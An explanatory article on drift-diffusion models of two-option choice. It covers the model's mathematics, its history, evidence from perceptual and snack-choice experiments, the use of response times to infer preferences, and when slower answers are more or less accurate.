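# Drift-diffusion models of choice: response time, accuracy and the value of further evidence

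## What is a drift-diffusion model, and what is it meant to explain?

A drift-diffusion model describes mathematically how a person or animal uses noisy evidence to choose between two options. In the model, the decision-maker keeps a running total of the evidence for one option against the other, and chooses as soon as the total reaches a threshold in either direction. Psychologists have used such models since the 1960s, and neuroscientists and economists adopted them later. In all three fields, the main appeal is that one process predicts both what people choose and how long they take.

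The standard laboratory example is a cloud of moving dots on a screen. Most of the dots jump about at random, the rest move steadily left or right, and the viewer has to say which. A single glimpse is rarely enough, so the viewer keeps watching and keeps a tally that goes up with each hint of rightward motion and down with each hint of leftward motion.

Suppose the dots are moving right, and the viewer will answer "right" if the tally reaches +1 and "left" if it reaches -1. For the first 0.2 seconds, the eyes and brain are still registering the display, and the tally stays at zero. It then climbs to 0.2 but falls to -0.3 after a chance run of leftward flicker. It rises again and reaches +1 0.7 seconds after it first moved. Pressing the key takes another 0.15 seconds, so the experimenter records a correct answer with a response time of 1.05 seconds. If the leftward flicker had lasted a little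 longer, the tally might have reached -1 first, and the viewer would have answered incorrectly.

### The parts of the model

In symbols, the tally at time t is

Z(t) = δt + σB(t),

with boundaries at +b and -b. The drift δ is the average rate at which evidence moves towards one option. B(t) is Brownian motion, the continuous random movement that physicists use to describe a particle jostled by molecules, and the noise σ sets the size of its fluctuations. The boundary b is the net evidence at which the decision-maker stops and chooses. The starting point is the value of the tally when accumulation begins: zero for someone with no initial leaning, nearer to one boundary for someone who expects or favours that answer. Non-decision time covers whatever part of the response time goes on perceiving the options and moving to respond.

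Waiting helps because the drift grows in proportion to time, while the standard deviation of the noise grows only with the square root of time. Suppose δ and σ both equal 1, with time in seconds. In a tenth of a second, the drift adds 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, so the tally moves the wrong way in nearly four out of ten such intervals. Over four seconds, if no boundary stopped the process, the drift would add 4 and the noise would have a standard deviation of only 2. At any fixed moment the accumulated evidence has a normal distribution, which is why Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005) call a model of this type a natural generalisation of signal detection theory, the classic account of judgments based on one noisy observation.

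Each component leaves its own trace in behaviour when the others stay fixed:

| Change | Effect on choices | Effect on response times |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger drift towards the better option | More accurate | Shorter, above all among the slow answers |
| More noise | Less accurate | Shorter, because chance carries the tally to a boundary sooner |
| Higher boundary | More accurate | Longer |
| Starting point nearer to one boundary | More answers of that kind | Those answers come sooner, the opposite ones later |
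| Longer non-decision time | None | Every answer comes later by the same amount |

Weak drift and a high boundary both make people slow, so a slow average alone does not show which is responsible. Accuracy and the shape of the response-time distribution help to separate the two. According to Ratcliff, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Diffusion Decision Model*, lower drift hardly delays the fastest answers but greatly delays the slowest, whereas a higher boundary noticeably delays the fastest answers too. They give the example of older adults, who in many tasks respond more slowly because they set higher boundaries and have longer non-decision times. Fitted drift in these tasks does not decline with age, which suggests that older adults are not slower because they take in poorer evidence.

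(Many papers, that one included, put the boundaries at 0 and a instead of -b and +b. The conversion is a = 2b, with an unbiased starting point at a/2.)

Evidence has no natural unit. If we double the drift δ, the noise σ, the boundary b and the starting point, every path becomes twice as tall and the boundaries are twice as far away. The paths still meet the boundaries at the same moments, so choices and response times do not change. Data can therefore determine only ratios such as δ/σ and b/σ, and researchers have to fix one of the three quantities at an arbitrary value. They nearly always fix the noise. But if tired viewers had twice the noise of rested ones, with the same drift and boundary, a researcher who set σ to 1 for everyone would wrongly conclude that fatigue had halved both the drift and the boundary.

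### The patterns to explain

In two-choice experiments, people answer easy questions faster than hard ones and make more mistakes when hurried. Forstmann, Ratcliff and Wagenmakers (2016), in *Sequential Sampling Models in Cognitive Neuroscience*, list less obvious regularities. The spread of response times grows in proportion to their mean. Distributions of response times have a long tail of slow answers, which gets longer as the task gets harder. In difficult tasks, wrong answers often take longer than right ones, but pressure to be quick can reverse this.

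The model predicts a long tail of slow responses because response times have a minimum but no maximum. Ratcliff and his co-authors count this among the strongest tests of the model, because it always predicts that skew and would fail on data without it. They also warn against checking averages alone. In one letter-discrimination experiment, a version in which only drift changed between conditions matched accuracy and the median response time well, but its predictions for the fastest and slowest responses were off by several hundred milliseconds.

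Ratcliff and colleagues intend the model to explain rapid judgments that take a second or two, such as which side to pass a car on, rather than choices that people make after long deliberation, such as whom to vote for. Even a rapid judgment has two parts, which Forstmann and colleagues describe as the decision to stop deliberating and then the decision itself. The boundary represents the decision to stop, which makes the model interesting to anyone who wants to know how much thought a choice deserves.

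### Perceptual and value-based choice

The dots task is a perceptual choice. Its correct answer is the direction in which the dots move, which the experimenter knows. Choosing between an apple and a chocolate bar is a value-based choice, which has no objectively correct answer. Experimenters therefore usually ask people to rate each snack beforehand, treat the higher-rated one as the better option, and take the drift to be proportional to the difference between the ratings. "Accuracy" then means agreement with one's own earlier ratings. This is a weaker standard because the ratings are noisy too. Someone who picks the lower-rated snack may have made a mistake in the choice or in the rating, or may now want something different.

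It is also less clear what the evidence could be. The dots keep supplying new information, while the apple doesn't change. Forstmann and her co-authors address a similar puzzle with the example of a chess player, who can see the whole position at once but has to work through it piece by piece because mental capacity is limited. For preferences, the evidence could take several forms. The person might recall, one after another, memories of eating apples and chocolate bars. Their attention might move between attributes, with thoughts of taste favouring the chocolate and thoughts of health favouring the apple. Or the brain's valuation of a snack might fluctuate from moment to moment, and deliberating might average out the fluctuations.

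The equation for Z(t) does not distinguish between these. In each case δ represents the average tendency and σ the fluctuation, so a good fit to snack choices is weak evidence about which one is right. They can still differ in detail. Ratcliff and colleagues mention dietary choices in which information about tastiness appears to arrive before information about healthiness. If so, the drift would change partway through the decision, and a model with constant δ would be wrong in that respect.

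### From line lengths to snack foods

In 1906, long before the drift-diffusion model, the psychologist Henmon reported that people compare two lines faster when the lengths differ more. In 1911 he sorted people's answers by response time and measured the accuracy of the quick and slow ones separately. Link and Tindall, in *Speed and accuracy in comparative judgments of line length*, later added a deadline to the same sort of task. Response times then stayed constant across levels of difficulty, and difficulty affected accuracy instead.

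The mathematics came from gambling and industrial statistics. In the gambler's ruin problem, two players stake one unit per game until one of them is bankrupt, and each player's capital rises and falls between two limits just as the viewer's tally does. Abraham Wald used such a process in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). An inspector, for example, might test items from a batch one at a time to find out whether the batch is good or bad. After each test, the inspector divides the probability of the result if the batch were bad by its probability if the batch were good, and adds the logarithm of this ratio to a running total. The inspector stops sampling when the total crosses an upper or a lower limit. For given error rates, no other procedure needs fewer items on average.

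Stone (1960), in *Models for Choice-Reaction Time*, proposed that people do something similar when they identify a signal. Stone split response time into input time, decision time and motor time, and applied Wald's test only to decision time. The paper contains no data because Stone thought the available experiments were too few and too poorly suited, and wanted to avoid rejecting models prematurely. The model predicts that, among all the trials on which a person gives a particular answer, decision times have the same distribution whether that answer is right or wrong, but experimenters do not find this.

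Stone's model moves in discrete steps. As the steps get smaller and more frequent, it becomes a diffusion. Ratcliff (1978), in *A Theory of Memory Retrieval*, used this continuous form to explain how people recognise an item they have seen before. The test item activates related items in memory, much as a ringing tuning fork sets off others, and evidence from each comparison accumulates as a continuous random walk. Ratcliff also let the drift vary randomly from trial to trial. This across-trial variability allows wrong answers to be slower than right ones, and it became part of the standard model. Around the turn of the century, neuroscientists found that the firing rates of single cells in monkeys making decisions rise in roughly the way the model's accumulated evidence does, and use of the model spread quickly after that.

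The move to preferences began with *Decision Field Theory* (Busemeyer and Townsend, 1993), which developed a theory of choice under uncertainty. In this theory, attention jumps between possible consequences. Consider a choice between 4 dollars for certain and a coin flip that pays 10 dollars on heads and nothing on tails. While the person thinks of heads, the gamble looks better by 6; while the person thinks of tails, the sure amount looks better by 4. If attention divides evenly, preference drifts towards the gamble at an average rate of 1, with a standard deviation of 5. The theory therefore explains where both drift and noise come from, which a bare drift-diffusion model leaves open. Unlike the plain model, it also lets earlier impressions fade or grow in influence during deliberation. *Survey of decision field theory* (Busemeyer and Diederich, 2002) covers applications to risky choices,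 goods with several attributes, choices among more than two options, and prices. From about 2010, researchers tied the drift in snack choices to where people are looking.

All these models belong to the family of sequential-sampling models, in which a decision-maker gathers noisy evidence piece by piece until there is enough. Ratcliff and Rouder (1998), in *Modeling response times for two choice decisions*, place the diffusion model in the random-walk branch of that family, where the decision depends on the difference in evidence between the options. In a race model, each option has its own accumulator, and the first to reach its own boundary determines the choice. Heathcote and Matzke (2022) describe the diffusion model as the special case in which any gain for one accumulator is an equal loss for the other. This special case works only for two options, whereas a race model can have any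 number.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

"Slower decisions are more accurate" and "hard decisions are slow" are claims about different comparisons, though people often treat them as the same fact.

One comparison is between easy and hard problems, as in Henmon's 1906 experiment with lines. The decision-maker stays the same while the strength of the evidence changes.

Another comparison is between cautious and hasty decision-makers, or between the same person on a careful day and on a hurried one. The problem stays the same and the boundary changes. Strictly, the term speed-accuracy trade-off refers only to this comparison, but many authors use it more loosely. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*, for example, applies it to differences between individuals, between experimental conditions, and between answers within a single condition.

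The last comparison is between quick and slow answers that one person gives to the same problem under unchanged instructions. Henmon tabulated this in 1911. The relevant measure is conditional accuracy, the accuracy among answers given at a particular response time. It does not always rise with response time. In the motion experiment reported in *Incorporation of a cost of deliberation time in perceptual decision making*, faster decisions about motion of the same strength were more accurate on average.

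## Why are choices slower near indifference?

In a drift-diffusion model, a small difference between two lines, or between two snacks, produces a weak drift. Without noise, the tally would rise at a constant rate δ and reach the boundary b after b/δ seconds, so halving the drift would double the decision time. With no drift, the tally would never move and the person would never choose. Noise eventually carries the tally to a boundary even then, so a nearly indifferent person does choose, but slowly and almost at random.

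Two formulas make this precise when the boundary is constant, the tally starts at zero, and the drift and noise do not vary during a decision or between repetitions of it. Suppose δ is positive, so +b is the better answer.

### Accuracy and mean decision time

The formula for accuracy comes from a fair-game argument. Imagine a bet that is worth exp(-2δZ/σ²) when the tally stands at Z. The drift pushes the tally up, which makes the bet worth less. The noise makes it worth more on average, because the exponential curve bends: a fall in the tally adds more to the bet than an equal rise takes away. With the factor 2δ/σ², these effects cancel exactly. (At a fixed time t, and without boundaries, the average of exp(-θZ) is exp(-θδt + θ²σ²t/2). The exponent is zero when θ = 2δ/σ².)

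So the bet is fair, and stopping at a boundary does not make it unfair. It is worth 1 at the start, when Z = 0, so its average value at the end must also be 1. If P is the probability of stopping at +b, then

P exp(-2δb/σ²) + (1 - P) exp(2δb/σ²) = 1,

and solving for P gives

P = 1/(1 + exp(-2δb/σ²)).

Mean decision time takes less work. The noise averages out to zero, so the mean evidence at the moment of stopping equals the drift multiplied by the mean decision time. That evidence is +b with probability P and -b otherwise, which averages to (2P - 1)b. Hence

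mean decision time = (2P - 1)b/δ = (b/δ) tanh(δb/σ²).

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, levels off at 1 when its argument is large, so with a strong drift the mean time is close to the noiseless b/δ. When the argument is small, tanh is close to the argument itself, so the mean time approaches b²/σ² as the drift goes to zero.

The table uses σ = 1, with times in seconds.

| Drift δ | Accuracy, b = 1 | Mean decision time, b = 1 | Accuracy, b = 2 | Mean decision time, b = 2 |
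|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | over 99.9% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 88% | 3.05 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 1.00 | 60% | 3.95 |
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 50% | 4.00 |

Adding the 0.35 seconds of non-decision time from the moving-dots example gives mean response times of 0.83 to 1.35 seconds for b = 1.

Close to indifference, the mean decision time hardly changes with the drift. When the drift falls from 0.5 to 0.1, with b = 1, accuracy drops by 18 percentage points but the mean time rises by only 0.07 seconds. Among easy choices, the drift affects time more than accuracy. When it rises from 2 to 4, accuracy increases only from 98% to almost 100%, while the mean time halves to about 0.25 seconds. Response times can therefore reveal how strong a preference is even when the person nearly always chooses the same option.

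A higher boundary also adds the most time when the options are closest. Doubling b adds about half a second to the easiest decisions in the table and about three seconds to those with a drift of 0.1. Accuracy at that drift rises from 55% to 60%.

### The choice curve

For choices between goods, suppose that the drift is proportional to the difference in value: δ = k(v_x - v_y), where v_x and v_y are the values of the two options and k is a constant. The formula for accuracy then becomes a formula for the probability of choosing x:

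P(x) = 1/(1 + exp(-(2kb/σ²)(v_x - v_y))).

This is a logistic curve. It passes through 50% where the values are equal, is steepest there, and flattens towards 0% and 100%. Economists call it the logit model and usually derive it without reference to time, by adding random errors to the value of each option. The drift-diffusion model gives the same curve, with a slope proportional to kb/σ². Choice frequencies alone cannot separate k from b, but with σ fixed at 1, the mean decision time at indifference gives b, and the slope of the curve then gives k.

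Economists have found the slowdown puzzling. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, note that people seem to spend the most time on the choices with the least at stake, since someone who is almost indifferent loses almost nothing by choosing wrongly. They explain that people do not know at the outset how close the options are, and take longer to discover that they are nearly indifferent than to recognise a clear preference. This explanation depends on people not knowing how close the options are, because, as Echenique and Saito (2017) point out in *Response Time and Utility*, someone who knew how much better one option was, but not which one, might decide quickly when the difference was small.

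### Evidence from gambles and snacks

Economists had evidence on the choice curve long before most of them were interested in response times. Mosteller and Nogee (1951), in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, offered Harvard students and Massachusetts National Guardsmen gambles based on poker dice. Each card showed a hand, such as 6-6-4-3-1, and a prize. Players who accepted the gamble rolled five dice and won the prize if they beat the hand or lost 5 cents if they didn't. They played with real money, starting each session with a dollar, and the experimenters told them the odds.

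Mosteller and Nogee wanted to measure how much different sums were worth to each player, so they needed to know when a player was indifferent. They kept the hand fixed, varied the prize, and called a player indifferent at the prize for which the player accepted the bet half the time. Moscati, in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, traces this method to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who had ranked stimuli such as lights by how often a viewer judged one brighter than another. Mosteller and Nogee set the utility of no change at 0 and the utility of losing 5 cents at -1. If a player with a one-in-three chance of winning was indifferent at some prize, that prize had a utility of 2, because 1/3 × 2 - 2/3 × 1 = 0.

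Players shifted gradually from refusing to accepting as the gamble improved. They sometimes chose the option with the lower estimated utility, but did so less often as the difference in utility grew, according to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' description of the data. One student's choices were so erratic that the experimenters could not draw a utility curve from them.

The utility scale is open to doubt. Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, objected that nearly every choice was between gambling and not gambling, so a taste or distaste for gambling would distort the results. They also objected that Mosteller and Nogee had to assume that players took the stated odds at face value. These are good reasons to distrust the exact utilities, but the finding that preference is a matter of degree doesn't depend on those utilities,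 because it was already visible in how often players accepted the same hand at different prizes. The drift-diffusion formula predicts such a gradual curve, but so do many other models of noisy choice.

A test of the model needs response times as well as choices, and preferably a measure of value that does not come from the choices. Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010) collected all three in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*. They recruited 39 Caltech students who regularly ate snacks such as crisps and chocolate bars and were not dieting, and asked them to eat nothing for three hours beforehand. Each student rated 70 foods from -10 to 10 by how much they would like to eat them at the end of the session. The experimenters dropped the foods with negative ratings and used the rest to make 100 choices for each student.

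The two foods in a pair differed by at most five rating points, so few of the choices were trivial, and no food appeared more than six times. The students looked at the centre of the screen for two seconds, then saw pictures of the two foods and took as long as they liked to choose one by pressing a key. At the end they ate the food they had chosen in one randomly selected trial, which gave them a reason to choose the food they preferred.

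The probability of choosing the left-hand food was a logistic function of the difference in ratings. Overall, the students chose the higher-rated food 78% of the time. They answered about 211 milliseconds faster for every extra point of difference between the ratings. They also looked back and forth less often when the ratings were further apart.

The drift-diffusion formulas can be compared with these curves in more detail. For the version of the model in which drift depends only on the difference in ratings, Krajbich and his co-authors set the boundaries at +1 and -1 and estimated a noise variance of 0.0004 per millisecond and a drift of 0.0002 per millisecond for each point of difference. With these values, the formulas give mean decision times of 2.5 seconds for equal ratings, 2.3 seconds for a one-point difference and 1.0 second for a five-point difference. They give an accuracy of about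 73% for a one-point difference and over 99% for a five-point difference.

That plain version failed the statistical tests of fit for both choices and response times. Krajbich and colleagues got a much better match, on trials they had not used for fitting, from a version in which the drift also depends on which food the person is looking at. So their data clearly show the slowdown and the S-shaped choice curve, but do not support the simplest account of the drift. Errors in the ratings may explain some of the poor fit. If a student gives two foods the same rating but slightly prefers one, the experimenter will count an easier choice as a case of indifference, and such errors flatten both curves.

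The pattern extends beyond food. Alós-Ferrer and his co-authors cite a 1937 study of favourite colours and later work on gambles and on payments at different dates. People are also slower to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close together, even though they know the answer.

### Reading preferences from response times

If people are slow because the options are close in value, researchers can use slow responses to infer which options are close. Chabris and colleagues did this with choices between a sum of money now and a different sum some days later. They estimated discount rates, which measure how fast a payment loses value as the wait for it gets longer, once from people's choices and once from response times alone. The results were nearly identical.

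Response times can also help to locate an error. In the preference-reversal phenomenon, people choose one lottery over another but then state a higher price for the one they rejected, typically when it has a large top prize. The error could be in the choice or in the price. If it is in the price, reversals should be most common when the two lotteries are close in value, because a small error is then enough to reverse their order. The choices that are later reversed should therefore be slow. Alós-Ferrer and other colleagues tested this prediction in 2016 and found that these choices were slow.

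These inferences work best within one person under constant conditions, because caution and non-decision time also affect speed.

Echenique and Saito work out what this idea implies when there is no randomness. In their model, a person always makes the same choice between x and y and always takes the same time, t(x, y), to make it. They ask when a set of choices and times is consistent with some utility function u and a rule that choices are faster when the difference in utility is larger. One requirement is that if someone chooses x over y, y over z and x over z, the choice of x over z is the fastest, because the difference in utility between x and z is the sum of the other two differences.

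A finite set of data has to meet a stronger condition, which Echenique and Saito call compensation. Suppose a person prefers chocolate to both apples and pretzels, and prefers both of those to rice cakes. The person chooses chocolate over apples faster than chocolate over pretzels. A faster choice implies a larger difference in utility, so pretzels must have higher utility than apples. But the person also chooses apples over rice cakes faster than pretzels over rice cakes. By the same reasoning, apples must have higher utility than pretzels, so no utility function can fit both comparisons. The general condition applies to loops of options of any length. The gains in utility around a loop must equal the losses, so the steps up cannot all be faster than the steps down that they offset.

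This gives experimenters a test that needs no ratings or formula for utility. Reversing the inequalities gives a test of the opposite theory, in which larger differences take more time. The model is deterministic, but people change their minds and vary in speed from one occasion to the next. Echenique and Saito acknowledge this limitation and describe the model as a first step.

### When choices are noisy

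In Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer's model, the difference in utility between x and y varies randomly from one occasion to the next around a fixed average. The person chooses x if the difference favours x at that moment, and y if it favours y. The researchers want to know the average, and they count the person as preferring x if the average favours x.

Researchers cannot work out from choice frequencies alone which option is better on average. Suppose someone chooses tea 60 times out of 100 and coffee 40 times. If tea was better by 1 unit of utility on each of the 60 occasions and coffee was better by 1 on each of the other 40, the average favours tea by 0.2. If coffee was instead better by 3 on its 40 occasions, the average favours coffee by 0.6, although the choice frequencies are the same. Researchers usually deal with this by assuming that the noise is symmetric, so that a deviation in one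 direction is as likely as an equal deviation in the other. Mosteller and Nogee needed such an assumption when they took acceptance half the time to mean indifference.

Symmetry can fail for ordinary reasons. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give the example of a choice between 1 dollar for certain and a one-in-twenty chance of 20 dollars. The person values a sum m at m^α, and α, which represents attitude to risk, varies evenly between 0.4 and 1.4. The person takes the safe dollar 60% of the time. Yet the gamble has the higher average utility, by about 0.05, because it is better by up to 2.31 when the person feels bold and worse by at most 0.83 when the person feels cautious. A researcher who assumed symmetric noise would infer the wrong preference. (One could reply that a person who usually takes the dollar prefers the dollar. The argument depends on defining preference by average utility, as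 models of this type do.)

Response times help because they indicate how large the momentary difference is. This requires that a larger difference always produces a faster answer, and that equally large differences take equally long whichever option they favour. The researcher doesn't need to know the exact relation between difference and time. For example, suppose two people, Ana and Ben, each choose between tea and coffee 100 times.

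| Answers given within | Ana: tea | Ana: coffee | Ben: tea | Ben: coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 15 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 2 seconds | 40 | 20 | 25 | 35 |
| 3 seconds | 55 | 32 | 45 | 39 |
| Any time | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

Ana and Ben both choose tea 60 times. Whatever cut-off is used for a fast answer, more of Ana's fast answers are for tea than for coffee. Fast answers correspond to large differences in liking, so large differences in favour of tea are more common for her than equally large ones in favour of coffee, however "large" is defined. Her average must therefore favour tea. Most of Ben's fastest answers are for coffee, so he may strongly prefer coffee on some days and slightly prefer tea on most, and the method can't be used to tell which drink he prefers on average.

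In general, let p be the share of choices of x, and let F_x(t) and F_y(t) be the proportions of x-choices and y-choices that the person has made by time t. The data reveal a preference for x if

F_y(t) ≤ [p/(1 - p)] F_x(t) for every t.

When p is one half, choices of y must be at least as slow as choices of x throughout the distribution. As p rises, the condition becomes easier to meet, and choices of y may be somewhat faster. Random variation in response times doesn't invalidate the method in a wide class of cases, provided it is independent of the preference. In the lottery example, the condition fails in both directions because the fastest answers are all for the gamble but most answers are for the safe dollar. The method therefore doesn't reveal the preference, whereas assuming symmetry would have led to the wrong conclusion.

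Data from a drift-diffusion model with an unbiased start always meet the condition, so the method recovers the direction of the drift. With a constant boundary, the condition holds because the two answers have the same distribution of decision times, as in Stone's model, so the favoured answer keeps the same lead at every cut-off. Alós-Ferrer and his co-authors prove that the result also holds when the boundary falls over time.

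An unequal starting point can make this method give the wrong answer. Suppose the tally starts close to the boundary for tea, out of habit, while the drift is weakly towards coffee. The person will choose tea more often and faster, so researchers using the method will conclude that the person prefers tea. Anything else that makes one answer quicker for reasons unrelated to value raises the same problem. Researchers cannot detect it from a single pair of options, because some combination of noise and speed fits any choices and response times for that pair. To test the theory, they have to look at several options together.

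### Predicting choices that nobody has observed

If researchers assume symmetric noise, they can use response times to rank two options that a person has never compared. Suppose someone chose chocolate over crackers in 80 of 100 trials and raisins over crackers in 60 of 100. The person prefers both to crackers, but researchers can't tell from these frequencies alone whether the person prefers chocolate to raisins, because the noise could differ between the two pairs.

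The solution is to sort the 80 choices of chocolate from fastest to slowest and take the response time of the fiftieth. With symmetric noise, the momentary difference between chocolate and crackers is larger than its average on half of the 100 occasions. Those occasions produced the 50 fastest choices of chocolate, so the fiftieth response time corresponds to the average difference. If that time is 1.2 seconds for chocolate and 1.9 seconds for raisins, chocolate is further above crackers than raisins are, and the person should prefer chocolate to raisins. Mean or median response times would not work, because the right point in the distribution depends on how often the person chose each option.

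The stronger assumption that the noise has the same shape for every pair, as it does in the logit model, gives an exact forecast of the probability of choosing chocolate over raisins. The forecast is the share of all chocolate-and-cracker trials that ended in a choice of chocolate within 1.9 seconds. If 68 of the 100 trials did, the forecast is 68%.

Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2023), in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, tested the ranking method on two existing datasets in which people chose between the same gambles many times. It correctly predicted 76% of new choices in one dataset and 72% in the other. Standard methods, which assume particular formulas for utility and noise, correctly predicted at most 60% and 59%. The 2021 version of *Time Will Tell*, by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, had already applied the ranking method to snack choices and predicted 81% of them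 correctly.

The gain over standard methods is large, but those methods are a weak benchmark. In a separate study, Garagnani found that several established measures of risk attitudes predicted new choices no better than assuming that everyone picks the gamble with the higher expected payout. The advantage disappeared when Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani forecast choice frequencies under the added assumption that noise has the same shape for every pair. The method also needs many repetitions of the same choice, which are rare outside the laboratory.

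In *Time is knowledge*, Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2026) extend the approach to other quantities that researchers cannot observe directly, such as willingness to pay, product quality and happiness. They work out which features of these quantities response times can reveal. *Time is Knowledge* (2024), an earlier version, explains that this depends on the assumed link between the quantity and response speed.

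Suppose 60% of people in each of two towns say in a survey that they are happy. In one town, those who say yes answer faster than their counterparts in the other town, and those who say no answer more slowly. If people answer faster the further they are from the borderline between happy and unhappy, average happiness is higher in that town. But this holds only if people in both towns take equally long to answer when they are equally far from the borderline. If people in one town read faster, comparing raw response times could mislead.

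## Are slower answers more accurate?

Slower answers are more accurate when people are slow because they are cautious, and less accurate when people are slow because the problem is hard. When one person answers the same problem many times with the same degree of caution, the slow answers may be more accurate than the quick ones, less accurate, or just as accurate. In the drift-diffusion model, which of these happens depends on whether the boundary changes during the decision.

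### More caution

In a problem with δ = 0.5 and σ = 1, raising the boundary from 1 to 2 increases accuracy from about 73% to 88% and the mean decision time from about 0.92 to 3.05 seconds. This is the speed-accuracy trade-off. Each further percentage point of accuracy takes more time than the last. Doubling the boundary again, to 4, increases accuracy to 98% and the mean time to 7.7 seconds. The second doubling therefore adds 10 percentage points in 4.7 extra seconds, while the first added 15 points in 2.1.

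The same averages could arise without anyone collecting more evidence. In the fast-guess model, which Ollman and Yellott proposed in the 1960s, a person either guesses as soon as the stimulus appears or examines it fully. More guessing makes answers faster and less accurate on average, although no answer is based on partial evidence.

Swensson (1972), in *The elusive tradeoff*, tested this idea with rectangles that were almost square. The viewer had to say whether the longer side leaned left or right. Each correct answer earned a fixed number of points, and time cost about $1.38 per second. Swensson varied the reward for a correct answer to change how much accuracy was worth.

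In the first experiment, the seven participants behaved much as the fast-guess model predicts. They either answered at chance after about 200 milliseconds or took longer and were right about 90% of the time. Swensson suspected that the payments had discouraged responses of intermediate speed. To do better than chance, participants needed 80 to 100 milliseconds more than they took to guess, so a hurried look at the rectangle earned less than a guess.

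Later experiments varied the reward much more widely, and one of them did not penalize the first 250 or 300 milliseconds of response time. Four of the five participants then traded accuracy for speed gradually. This pattern remained after Swensson removed every answer faster than 250 milliseconds, and hidden guesses among the remaining answers could not explain it. The fifth participant kept much the same speed and accuracy whatever the payment.

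People also differ in caution when they all face the same payments. Kuroda, Tump and Kurvers (2025), in *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads*, asked people online whether a brief display contained more red or more blue dots. Participants earned 100 points for a correct answer and lost 2 for each second they took. The 84 people in the final sample took 2.27 seconds on average and were right 67% of the time. When they worked alone, slower people tended to be more accurate. The correlation between mean response time and accuracy was 0.57 (95% interval 0.39 to 0.76).

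Differences in ability could have distorted this correlation, but Kuroda and colleagues also fitted a drift-diffusion model to each person's answers. People with higher boundaries were slower and more accurate, while people with stronger drift were more accurate but not clearly faster or slower. The correlation therefore seems to come mainly from differences in caution.

The same people then worked in pairs, and each could see the other's answer immediately. The partner with the lower boundary tended to answer first. Pairs were less accurate on average when that partner's boundary was especially low, while the other partner's boundary made no clear difference. Even so, people were about as accurate in pairs as alone. The hastier partners raised their boundaries in pairs, and the more cautious ones gave less weight to their partner's choice.

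### Harder problems

At a fixed boundary, weaker drift makes answers both slower and less accurate, because the extra time is far too short to make up for the weaker evidence. With b = 2 and σ = 1, a person is right 88% of the time at a drift of 0.5 but only 60% of the time at a drift of 0.1. To reach 88% at the weaker drift, the person would need a boundary of 10 and take 76 seconds on average. In general, if the drift is five times weaker, reaching the same accuracy takes 25 times as long.

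A deadline can remove the difference in speed, as in Link and Tindall's experiment, but not the difference in accuracy.

In older experiments that presented easy and hard problems in random order, people took longer over the hard ones and made more mistakes on them. Swensson further concluded that people had not fixed the length of each decision in advance, and that if they were waiting until they were confident enough to answer, they must have accepted less confidence as time went on.

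In the drift-diffusion model, slower answers can be less accurate even if the boundary never moves. Noise is more likely to carry the tally to the wrong boundary when the drift is weak, so a tally of 2 is less reliable on a hard problem than on an easy one. A person who does not know how hard the problem is will stop at 2 in both cases.

### The same problem, many times

Now suppose that one person faces the same problem again and again. The drift and noise are the same each time, the tally starts at zero, and the boundaries are +b(t) and -b(t), which may change during the decision. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, prove that, among answers given at time t,

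probability of being right / probability of being wrong = exp(2δb(t)/σ²),

where δ is positive and +b(t) is the correct answer. Conditional accuracy therefore rises with decision time if the boundary rises, falls if the boundary falls, and stays the same if the boundary is constant.

The proof compares each path of the tally with its mirror image. Divide the time up to t into short intervals of length h, and let x be the change in the tally during one of them. This change has a normal distribution with mean δh and variance σ²h, so its probability density is proportional to

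exp(-(x - δh)²/(2σ²h)).

The density of the opposite change, -x, is proportional to

exp(-(x + δh)²/(2σ²h)).

Dividing the first by the second gives exp(2δx/σ²), and h cancels out.

The likelihood ratio for a whole path is the product of these ratios over all the intervals. The changes along a path that ends at +b(t) add up to b(t), so whatever its route, the path is exp(2δb(t)/σ²) times as likely as its mirror image, which ends at -b(t). Because the boundaries are symmetric, if a path first touches a boundary at time t, its mirror image first touches the opposite boundary at the same time. Each path to a correct response at time t is therefore paired with a path to an error that is less likely by the same factor, so this factor is the odds that a response at time t is correct. Letting the intervals shrink towards zero gives the result for Brownian motion.

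(The published proof takes a slightly different route. It first compares the two end points and then uses the fact that, once the start and end of a Brownian path are fixed, its shape in between does not depend on the drift.)

With δ = 0.5 and σ = 1, a constant boundary of 2 gives 88% accuracy at every decision time. If the boundary instead falls from 2 at the start to 1 after three seconds and 0.5 after six, accuracy is 73% for answers at three seconds and 62% for answers at six.

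### Why extra time may not help

The result for a constant boundary is surprising because more time normally means more information, and accuracy does rise with time if somebody else decides when the person must answer. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, consider a person who has no boundary and, when interrupted, chooses whichever option the tally favours. The probability of being right at time t is then Φ(δ√t/σ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. In the same example, this probability is 69% after one second, 84% after four and 93% after nine.

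People who decide for themselves when to stop answer quickly when the early evidence happens to be strong, and slowly when the evidence is weak or mixed. With a boundary of 2, a correct answer after one second means that the tally rose at four times its average rate of 0.5 per second, while a correct answer after eight seconds means that it rose at half the average rate. This selection tends to make quick answers more accurate, but the longer observation behind slow answers has the opposite effect.

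The effects of selection and extra information cancel exactly when the boundary is constant, because the person always stops with the same net evidence. If a run of rightward flicker raises the tally by 1 and an equal run of leftward flicker lowers it by 1, the odds return to what they were, so watching both runs doesn't change the expected accuracy. If the boundary falls over time, slow answers rest on less net evidence than quick ones, so selection outweighs the extra information and slow answers are less accurate. The reverse is true if the boundary rises.

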